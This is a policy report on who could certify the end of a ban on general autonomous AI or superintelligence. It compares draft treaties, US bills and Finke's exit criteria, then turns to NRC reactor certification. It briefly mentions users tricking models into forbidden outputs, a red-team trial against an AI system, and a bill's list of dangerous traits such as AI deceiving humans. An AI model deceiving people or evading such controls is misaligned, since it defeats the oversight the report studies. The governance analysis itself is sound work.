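# Institutions and procedures for certifying that a ban on general autonomous AI may end

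## What the ban covers and what it means to certify its end

A conditional ban on general autonomous AI prohibits building AI systems that combine wide scope, expert-level ability and the capacity to carry out long tasks without close human direction. It lasts until stated conditions hold. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several versions since 2025, some as national law and some as a treaty. Their drafters concentrated on which systems the ban covers, how inspectors would track computer chips and what happens to violators. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that how a ban would end has had much less attention. Finke also examined the exit clauses of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The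 clauses deal mainly with states that want to leave before then.

In this report, the exit criteria are the conditions that must be met before anyone may relax or end the ban. The certifier is the person or body that officially determines whether they have been met.

As of December 2026, no general ban is in force, and capable AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) are widely used. Bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it in September, and President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI that same week (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

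### Which systems fall inside

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, identifies the dangerous kind of AI by its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far the system can act without a person steering it. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can do, including tasks nobody trained it for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, by which Aguirre means competence at the level of top human experts.

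Aguirre's example of a system with all three features is an AI that could run much of a research hospital. It would read patients' results as they arrived, follow all the medical literature, propose diagnoses and treatments, run clinical trials and schedule staff, doing each job at least as well as the hospital's best specialists. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, falls outside the ban because it is narrow, though highly capable. Tool AI is AI that lacks at least one of the three features and stays under human direction. Aguirre does not call all tool AI safe, and he would still regulate systems with two of the features.

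The ban's boundaries are less clear than the examples suggest. Aguirre treats his categories as points on continuous scales, and he concedes that greatly increasing one feature tends to increase the others. A very general and capable system that only answers questions may need little more than a software wrapper to start acting on its own, so a developer could build a banned system without training anything new.

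Partly for this reason, drafters often limit something easier to count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. Aguirre, who proposes a cap of his own, calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A cap on computation covers safe and dangerous systems alike, so somebody must raise it once large systems can be made safe. Finke suggests that a ban on the dangerous capabilities themselves might never need to end, since it would not cover harmless systems. But nobody has yet specified capability levels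 in a way that would hold up against developers trying to get around them.

Superintelligence goes beyond general autonomous AI and far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In Aguirre's scheme, general autonomous AI does what the best human experts do, while superintelligence outperforms all of human expertise combined. Several proposals ban only superintelligence by name, but the name is a poor guide to what they cover. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence by stopping well short of it, before anyone builds a human-level system that can automate AI research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, sets the threshold lower still. It defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Aguirre's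 table from early 2025 lists language models of the time as already performing at average human level over a range of tasks, so on a literal reading the bill might cover products that people have used for years. Certifiers in charge of ending a "superintelligence ban" could therefore be ruling on very different systems under different proposals.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Aguirre directs, published the best-known exit criteria in an October 2025 petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it.

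The text gives no further exit procedure. It does not say who would decide whether the conditions are met, or how. It leaves open which scientists count, whether those employed by AI companies are among them, how large a majority makes a consensus, and who announces that one exists. It also does not say which public must agree or how to measure that agreement. The prohibition must stay until both conditions hold, but nothing obliges anyone to lift it when they do. The scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will be* done safely, which requires them to predict how its developers will behave as well as judge their methods. A researcher could think a safety technique sound and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

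Supporters regard the gaps as deliberate. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their early arguments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who once worked at OpenAI, said that the Statement was not a detailed policy proposal. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could rightly demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of a petition but not of a statute or a treaty, because the people bound by the ban will one day claim that the conditions for lifting it have been met and expect an answer. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the Statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a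 ban in the usual sense. If Russell is right, the arrangement resembles a licence, and someone must judge whether the safety measures are adequate.

### Finding the facts, accepting the risk, changing the law

Discussions of "certifying safety" often conflate three acts. The first is finding the facts about what the systems would do, how likely serious harm is, and how well the safeguards work. The second is judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The third is changing the law, which is the actual decision to lift the ban and may belong to a body other than the certifier.

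Finke's discussion of expert councils shows why the difference matters. Suppose the states in an agreement appoint a council and ask it how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction is over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government could fully trust the council's competence and still reject its conclusion, because it might worry more about mass unemployment than the council does, or be more or less cautious. If the council estimated that lifting the ban carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, Scher and colleagues would presumably refuse, since they call a 10 percent chance unacceptable and note that the nuclear industry guards against far smaller risks. A government that expects the technology to cure its citizens' diseases might accept. Neither would be mistaken about AI, and more AI research would not necessarily lead them to agree.

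The wording of the exit criteria determines who decides how safe is safe enough. If the criterion is only that the technology be "safe", the certifier must decide, whatever its official role. Drafters can instead set specific tests in advance. Finke considers a list of technical problems modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems, the famous open questions in mathematics, with the council checking only whether someone has solved them. The council's task is then purely factual, because the drafters have already decided how much progress is enough. But if they chose the wrong problems, the council could truthfully report that all of them were solved while the systems remained dangerous. Finke does not regard any of the conditions in the paper as sufficient alone.

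The Statement's first condition mixes the factual question with the question of acceptability, since "safely" implies a threshold of acceptable risk. Scientists have a special claim to be heard on how probable a disaster is, but not on how much risk everyone else should bear. Perhaps the requirement of public buy-in is meant to address the second question, but the Statement does not assign one question to scientists and the other to the public.

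Finke would have a new organisation propose the exit criteria and the member states agree to them, partly so that no single body can set them too loosely or too strictly. This separates expert findings from the power to change the law, so states could fail to act on a positive finding, or lift the ban without one.

### Two errors, and the choice between them

A certifier can err by lifting the ban while the danger remains or by keeping it after the danger has been dealt with. For any given body of evidence, a stricter test makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

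The factual finding and the value judgement can be combined in a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the danger remains, *L* the loss from lifting the ban prematurely and *R* the loss from keeping it needlessly. Lifting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently when *p* is below *R* / (*L* + *R*). If premature lifting is 99 times as bad as needless retention, the certifier should wait until the probability of remaining danger falls below 1 percent. Fact-finding provides an estimate of *p*, but the ratio of *L* to *R* is a value judgement, and it strongly affects the threshold. For someone who treats extinction as an unlimited loss, the threshold is zero, and only certainty would justify lifting the ban. Most advocates of a ban do not go that far. The risk that thezvi would accept is "very low" and "not zero".

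Aguirre thinks rushing risks a greater loss than waiting, because a rushed mistake may be permanent, while nearly everyone would still get the benefits after a delay. He acknowledges that slower progress on cures for diseases would be a real loss. That loss is greater than his phrase "almost everyone" suggests, because people who die in the meantime never get the benefits. Keeping the ban also carries risks. Aguirre expects limits on computation to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation. If the ban stayed in place after the reason for it had gone, it would still need enforcing, and developers would have an increasingly strong case for ignoring it.

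Different groups are also likely to push towards each of the two errors. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the letter of the exit criteria, regardless of the purpose behind them. Others may spend resources to keep the ban after safe development becomes possible.

A ban can be lifted in stages. Finke distinguishes relaxation, such as raising the limit on training computation, from termination, which ends the agreement permanently, and envisages gradual increases. Relaxation lets the certifier examine the results of one step before taking the next. But it is only partly reversible, because a capability that has spread is very hard to withdraw.

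If the certifier is deadlocked or the states cannot agree, the default rule determines whether the ban continues or lapses. Under the Statement, the prohibition continues until both conditions hold. An agreement with a fixed term lapses unless its members vote to renew it, so the burden of persuasion falls on those who want to keep the ban.

### Certifying what nobody may build

Under a ban on general autonomous AI, nobody may lawfully build the system whose safety is in question, so the certifier must rely on other evidence. Regulators can usually examine what they approve, as when a drug agency reviews the results of trials in which people took the drug.

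Theory is one substitute. Some researchers hope to extract the algorithm from a trained neural network and prove mathematically that it meets a safety requirement. Aguirre reports that such proofs work today for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI-written proofs to extend their reach. Yet even strong supporters of a halt do not make proof the test for ending it. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence, calls a proof of good behaviour probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about the real world rests on assumptions that may be false. The two positions are compatible, because a proof can establish that a person is able to switch a program off without establishing that anyone will notice in time that they should.

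Smaller systems are another source of evidence. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, the certifier could study anything trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues believe that the hardest problems in making AI pursue human goals will probably appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, success with small systems is much weaker evidence than failure, since larger models have repeatedly turned out to have abilities that their makers did not predict. As an example of failure, they point out that developers cannot yet stop users from tricking today's models into forbidden outputs, and they infer that developers are not ready for harder problems.

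Even direct testing can mislead when it is narrower than real use. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to draw harmful output from an AI system on ten test cases. None succeeded on all ten, but when the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

A clean record under the ban is also weak evidence about the systems that the ban has kept from being built. One incident tracker that Finke cites counted 370 cases of AI-related harm in 2025. A steep fall in that number would show that the permitted systems had become safer or their users more careful. And someone who wanted the ban to stay could spoil the record by causing incidents on purpose.

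Another option is a supervised exception, in which an authorised project builds a more powerful system under guard so that the certifier can study it. This is the most direct reply to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who objected to the Statement because he could not see how existing research would proceed under an "until proven safe" rule. Aguirre's essay contains the best argument against such an exception. Once a developer has built a system at great expense, the pressure to use it is enormous, and so is the temptation to leak or steal it. He calls building first and judging afterwards "a dangerous road". Somebody would also have to certify that the test system is safe enough to build, and the evidence for that would again come from theory and from smaller systems. Small steps ease this difficulty, because each finding then concerns a system only slightly stronger than the last. They do not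 remove it if Scher and colleagues are right that the worst failures arrive late, since the record up to that point could look reassuring.

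## Who would end the ban under published proposals

The published proposals identify a body that could loosen a ban more clearly than they define the test it should apply. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the fullest procedure, but the rules on who could end the ban and how are spread across several articles.

### A veto each for Washington and Beijing

The draft gives control to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The two can admit others later. Every proactive decision of the Council needs consensus. The Coalition Technical Body works under the Council, tracking chips, reviewing training runs and proposing changes to the technical rules. The Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for four years and can recall that person early. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions.

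The other member states are bound by the treaty but have no vote. They may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and they may attend a review conference every three years. An amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree, even if other member states object. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that the United States and China already lead in AI, and that an agreement can adapt faster when few parties have to approve a change. They also see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits.

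The agreement has unlimited duration, and none of its articles states a condition for ending it. In the paper accompanying the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems successfully for years, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. Leaders might add unemployment or the concentration of power. But Scher and colleagues call the details open to debate, and the treaty text does not bind the Council to any of these conditions, so the two governments could lift or keep the ban whether or not they are met.

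Governments might also vote to end the ban while still believing the technology unsafe. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could one day weigh the danger of a secret project that the treaty has failed to stop against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

A state that disagreed with a decision to lift the ban could appeal only to the Council, which would have made that decision. The draft has a dispute procedure with short deadlines (36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to answer it), but it was designed for accusations between member states, and the Council rules on them.

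### Raising the limit without an amendment

The draft distinguishes amendments from technical changes. Only "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose or to the governance structure require an amendment. Raising the figure of 10^24 operations would not, even though it appears among the definitions in the main text. Article IV lets the technical body modify the training limits, and Article XIV confirms that it may change definitions subject to the Council's veto.

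The draft is less clear about how much consent a technical change needs. Under Article III the Director-General *proposes* changes, while under Article IV the technical body *modifies* the limits. On one reading the Council must approve a higher limit by consensus, and on the other the new limit stands unless somebody vetoes it. Either government can block the change in both cases, so the difference matters only when one of them neither approves nor vetoes it, perhaps because it is between administrations or does not want its voters to see it approving. The technical route is also less visible, because the Council must send a proposed amendment to all member states with its rationale and expected effects, but the draft does not require this for a technical change.

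The Director-General can change the training limit immediately, without the Council, where "inaction poses a security risk". The change holds for thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues presumably had a lower limit in mind, but the wording also allows a higher one. A Director-General could argue that keeping the current limit is a security risk because a state outside the treaty is about to overtake its members.

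A developer could do a lot of training in thirty days. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. If each chip worked as efficiently in a larger cluster, a data centre with 100,000 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in thirty days, roughly 250 times the limit. Either government could presumably veto the change before the thirty days ended, but any model already trained would still exist. Restricting the emergency power to reductions would close this gap.

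The technical body can also grant exceptions for activities that the Director-General deems safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The exceptions may include training runs above the limit, under supervision and again subject to veto. Many such exceptions could relax the ban considerably without changing the official limit.

Article I, which prohibits developing superintelligence by any means, would remain in force despite all of this. A limit so high that it restrained nobody would arguably count as a fundamental revision. But the draft sets no figure at which an adjustment becomes a repeal, and the Council would decide when that point had been reached.

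### A council of fifteen

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shares much of this wording but distributes the power differently. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, in which each member state has one vote, and a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats on the Executive Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

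When the Director-General proposes a technical change, this council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could raise the training limit even if the United States and China both opposed it. No single government could keep the ban in place, which helps prevent it from lasting longer than necessary, but a power that lost such a vote might not feel bound by the result for long.

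### A pause that ends when the rules are written

The American bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, according to the September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would also pause advanced AI in general until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models.

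The pause would end once a department exists and has published rules, even if nobody has found that advanced AI has become safe. The department would then judge safety one system at a time. Roll Call reports that developers would submit their plans before development and need the department's final approval before public deployment. A board of AI experts would advise the department but, judging by the sponsors' summary, would not make decisions. A developer could presumably challenge a rejection in court, as it could with other federal agencies' decisions.

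Under this trigger, an administration that wanted to end the pause could rush out minimal rules. An administration that opposed having an AI department and refused to set one up would keep the pause in force indefinitely.

The bill's summary includes no way to end the superintelligence ban, so ending it would take another act of Congress. Some of the bill's supporters may want a less permanent ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

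The department could also loosen this ban in practice without a change to the statute. As the enforcer, it would have to decide which systems count as superintelligence, and the bill's broad definition gives it wide discretion. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. If it found that a developer had removed one, the banned system would presumably become lawful, so the finding would in effect certify the system. The summary sets no standard of proof for such a finding.

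Sanders wrote a much more exact exit rule into the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. According to the text in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, that law must be one that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" and "expressly terminates" the moratorium. Congress would therefore both write the law and certify that the moratorium may end. A law that regulated AI thoroughly but omitted the termination clause would leave the moratorium in place.

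### Agencies, periods and audits

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that an international agency could lower the limit on computation, or raise it if doing so is "deemed safe and advisable". The agency would judge the facts, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the limit itself, so one body would perform all three acts that the previous section separated.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional treaty" under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit developers above a computation threshold and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Development could therefore continue unless the network found such risks, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would require approval before anything above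 its limit could start.

### Finke's case for writing the conditions later

Finke is the only one of these writers to make the exit the main subject. The eight treaty regimes in the survey offered no criterion to copy, so Finke set out four qualities that a good condition for relaxing an AI agreement should have:

- *Accuracy*: the condition holds only when somebody has dealt with the risks, even if companies or opponents try to game it.
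- *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether it holds.
- *Preservation of sovereignty*: states keep a plausible way out if their view of AI changes.
- *Precedent*: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would care more about the other three criteria. Finke then grades seven candidate conditions.

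| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
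| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent, even if it has no exit condition. Finke gives this option a medium grade for accuracy because unanimous consent is decent evidence that the risk has fallen, though the ban might outlast the danger. Finke gives an absence of incidents the same grade, which looks generous because it is weak evidence.

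Only "progress in preparedness" scores high on accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. One version would require that researchers can completely explain the outputs of a model above a set level of capability by listing the concepts it computes with. Another would require provable safety guarantees for a class of systems that could deliver a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Without the economic requirement, a proof about a trivial program might satisfy the condition. A third would require every member state to file a report on how it would handle job losses and its dealings with other countries, which a government could do without carrying out any of those plans. Finke recommends none of them yet and thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts today would return contradictory answers with no clear majority.

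Finke proposes imposing the AI restrictions from the start and setting the conditions for relaxing them later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members were too uncertain to commit to specific measures and agreed to research them first. That convention set no binding limits on emissions in the meantime, but Finke would restrict AI immediately because it develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. A few years under the restrictions would also show how they affect safety research.

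The agreement would last five years. During that time the member states would set up an organisation to propose the conditions for ending the ban and later determine whether they are met. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the member states would have to accept them. If the member states could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two more years or let it end.

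This compromise, which Finke recommends, fits poorly with the ranking because it has no grade for accuracy, the quality that matters most. Its accuracy depends on what the new organisation writes. If the organisation writes nothing acceptable, the agreement falls back on a time limit, which Finke grades low on accuracy. Finke also points out that developers who expect a time-limited ban to lapse can spend its last years preparing to advance rapidly, and that lobbyists can organise around its expiry date.

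The fallback also gives more bargaining power to governments that want the ban to end, because any one of them can end it by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing the extension. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign, so more than thirty states could do this. Finke allows that drafters might let a smaller group of states approve the conditions, which would make them harder to block. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, a single veto in the Council keeps the ban going.

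The two papers also disagree about how long the ban should last. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that can run for decades. Finke's agreement could lapse after five years, or seven with the extension, before the alignment problem is solved.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who decides | Test | How the decision passes | If nobody decides |
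|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China, with a technical body under them | Suggestions only | Consensus for amendments; either can veto technical changes | Ban continues |
| If Anyone Builds It (changes to the limits) | Council of fifteen states | The council's own judgement | Majority vote if consensus fails | Limit stays |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | New federal department | Rules and a review process exist | The department issues them | Pause continues |
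| Sanders and Casar, superintelligence ban | Congress | None named | New legislation | Ban continues |
| U.S. Senate data-centre bill | Congress | A law that ensures safety and prosperity | The law must expressly end the moratorium | Moratorium continues |
| Aguirre | International agency | "Safe and advisable" | The agency's decision | Limit stays |
| Finke | New organisation, under conditions the states accept | To be written within five years | Agreement among the states | Agreement ends after five years, or seven |

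### The power to say when

The *Statement on Superintelligence* can be criticized for not naming anyone to decide when the ban ends. More detailed drafts do name a decision-maker, but can be criticized for giving it a great deal of power. The Council in Scher and colleagues' treaty would decide for the whole world whether anyone may build this highly consequential technology, and two governments could make that decision on their own.

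Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarians could misuse parts of their plan, such as the centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that having no agreement would be worse. Without one, they expect a private company, perhaps together with government agencies, to build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They would limit abuse by sharing control among several states, defining powers narrowly and requiring transparency.

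This is a reasonable defence of having an agreement, but a much weaker defence of a council of two, since the fifteen-member draft would also keep superintelligence out of a single company's hands. It also leaves out the moment when the certifier would have the most power. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest is a globally monitored AI project, and Finke assumes that everybody else would remain under the old restrictions while it worked. Whoever certified that the conditions held would in effect give one organisation a monopoly on the technology. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single member state. If the treaty required a particular country to take part in the project, that country could keep the ban in force by staying out.

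### A delay that one company can end

A developer can also stop on its own. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, judges its own progress and can resume at any time.

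Casar had criticised this kind of arrangement two months earlier, telling reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. Finke hopes to build on such commitments. AI companies already set conditions that they must meet before they release a model, and Finke urges them to develop these into conditions that would be sufficient for relaxing an international agreement. Outsiders could then hold the companies to a published standard. That standard would need to be much stricter than the existing release conditions, because a company's release condition covers its own next model, while relaxing a treaty frees every developer, including careless ones.

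## A national regulator, on the model of nuclear reactor certification

A developer that sets its own conditions can also change them. Under a regulator, the developer no longer makes that decision and needs permission in advance, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires for civilian reactors in the United States. The NRC can also certify a reactor design before anyone has built it, so its staff have to judge a machine that does not exist yet. A ban on general autonomous AI would create a harder version of this problem.

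US law forbids anyone to build or run a commercial reactor without a licence. This is in effect a standing ban to which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants exceptions one at a time, so nobody ever has to declare that reactors in general are safe. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a similar arrangement would follow the pause, with a federal department reviewing AI systems one by one.

### From first talks to a certified design

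Certification follows Part 52 of the NRC's regulations. It starts with voluntary talks, in which the developer explains the design and can ask the staff to approve new methods early. These talks settled some questions before NuScale Power applied, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022).

Once the developer applies, the staff check that the application is complete enough to review. They then send written questions, audit the developer's calculations and tests, run their own calculations, and write a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created, reviews the staff's work and reports to the commissioners, who need not follow its advice.

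A certification is a regulation, so the NRC must publish a draft and invite public comment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also lets the commissioners hold a hearing on it. The president appoints up to five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and they adopt the final rule by majority vote. Certifications lasted 15 years (NRC, *Duration of certification*) until July 2025, when the term rose to 40 years (eCFR, *Duration of certification*).

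| Step | Who can stop the design |
|---|---|
| Preliminary talks | The developer, by walking away |
| Application | NRC staff, by declining to accept it for review |
| Staff review | NRC staff, by withholding a favourable finding, though the commissioners can overrule them |
| Committee review | Nobody, though the committee's doubts can cause delay |
| Public comment | Nobody, though opponents can later go to court |
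| Certification rule | A majority of the commissioners |
| Licence for a particular site | The commissioners, or a state that bans new reactors |

If nobody acts, the design remains uncertified. Certification does not give anyone permission to build. A power company also needs a licence for its site, and the commissioners must find that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in that licence before it starts up.

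### The NuScale review

NuScale's small modular reactor was the first that the NRC reviewed. The design put up to 12 reactor modules of 50 megawatts each in a shared pool. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, and the safety systems need no electricity.

The company applied on 31 December 2016, and the staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020. The rulemaking took another two and a half years. According to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the agency published a draft in July 2021 and took comments for 105 days, and the final rule took effect on 21 February 2023.

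NuScale's account of the review, Bergman's *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (2021), reports that the NRC spent more than 250,000 hours on it, the committee held about 40 meetings, and the application and review together cost over half a billion dollars. The industry's trade association, NEI (2018), put NRC fees at $12 million for the preliminary talks and expected another $55–65 million for the review, together roughly a seventh of the total. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) similarly reports that a small-reactor developer had spent about $300 million, of which $4 million went on fees. But fees understate the cost of regulation, because they exclude the applicant's own work. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reports that NuScale spent more than two million labour hours compiling the information for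 its application.

The advisory committee's main contribution concerned boron, which is dissolved in the cooling water and limits the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. Boron stays behind when the water boils, so the steam condenses into boron-free water. After some accidents, enough of this water could collect and flow into the core to restart the reaction. The committee said that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until the problem was resolved, according to the staff's reply (Nieh (2020), in *NuScale Area of Focus*). NuScale then changed the design, but an NRC engineer objected to the agency's approval of the changes and set out the evidence in a dissenting report (Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*). The committee had no veto but still obtained a change to the reactor, presumably because the commissioners would have found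 it awkward to certify a design that their own experts would not endorse.

The committee supported certification that July, in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), but some members thought NuScale should have finished its work on the steam generators first. Some also objected to an exemption from a rule on keeping the reactor shut down after an accident. The NRC granted all 17 exemptions that NuScale requested, including this one.

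The NRC certified the design with three issues unresolved:

- whether a shielding wall with large pipes running through it would protect workers from radiation
- whether a system for monitoring gas after an accident could leak
- whether the steam generator tubes would survive surges in the water flowing through them.

Any company that applies to build the reactor must resolve the remaining issues. The NRC considered it safe to leave them until then because each concerned an isolated part of the plant. Bergman objected that the agency had not previously demanded so much detail about shielding, and that there was no good reason to leave the gas system out of the certification.

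The steam generator issue arose partly because NuScale had weakened its claims. In the second version of its application, NuScale stated that a device at the mouth of each tube would prevent the surges. In the third, it claimed only that the device would keep them within acceptable limits, and in a later version, only that it would make them less likely. The staff had relied on the earlier wording in their evaluation and noticed the gaps only after issuing an advanced version of their report.

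One staff member disputed the analysis of how the building would withstand an earthquake. The objection went to a review panel, then to a senior director, then on appeal to the agency's top official. The process ended in May 2022, after 20 months, when the agency gave a fuller explanation but kept the same conclusion.

By the time the certification took effect, NuScale was preparing a larger version. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic, had told Utility Dive in 2020 that the company planned to sell a different design from the one the staff had just approved. NRC (2025) announced the approval of the later design, with six modules of 77 megawatts each, less than two years after accepting the application. Camacho (2025), in *NuScale secures NRC approval for second small reactor design*, connects the record speed with pressure from the White House. Such pressure can explain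 only part of the speed, because the staff already knew the earlier design and, according to the NRC's schedule, had drafted their evaluation by November 2024, before President Trump returned to office.

Certification has not been enough to get a plant built. NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled their planned plant in November 2023 after its estimated cost rose, and in 2025 the company was still looking for its first US customer, according to Utility Dive.

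### How the NRC measures acceptable risk

The legal test for a reactor is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, which leaves a lot to judgement. In 1986 the NRC added quantitative safety goals. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbours' risk of accidental death or their risk of dying from cancer. These effects are too small to measure directly, so engineers estimate two other quantities. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel. *Large release frequency* is the expected number that also release a lot of radioactive material. For new designs, the NRC's targets are below one in 10,000 per year for core damage and below one in a million per year for large releases.

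The estimates come from a probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and work out how the safety systems could fail after each one. If event *i* occurs *f*<sub>i</sub> times a year, and the safety systems then fail to protect the core with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the core damage frequency is the sum of *f*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>i</sub> over all events.

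NuScale's emergency cooling shows how much shared failures can change the result. The cooling works if at least one of three vent valves and at least one of two recirculation valves open. Suppose, for illustration, that each valve fails once in 1,000 attempts and that the failures are independent. The cooling would then fail about once in a million attempts, nearly always because both recirculation valves failed. If deposits in the water jammed both at once in one of every 10,000 attempts, the cooling would fail about 100 times as often. The advisory committee was worried about this kind of shared failure.

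NuScale's calculated risk was far below the NRC's targets, but the committee wrote that such low results "cannot be validated with confidence at this time". A risk assessment covers only the accidents that somebody has thought of, and the most important omission from NuScale's was the boron problem.

Operating history provides a rough check on such calculations. The world's power reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one for every 4,000 years of operation, which is more frequent than the American target allows, though all five reactors were older designs.

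The safety goals separate two of the acts involved in lifting a ban. The commissioners decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and engineers then estimate the risk of each design. In practice the two overlap. For example, NuScale and the staff disagreed over whether the safety analysis had to assume that a certain valve would fail to close. NuScale took the dispute to the commissioners, who told the staff in July 2019 not to assume it. This decision about how cautious to be also changed what the analysis had to show for the design to be found safe.

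### Faster reviews and pressure on the commission

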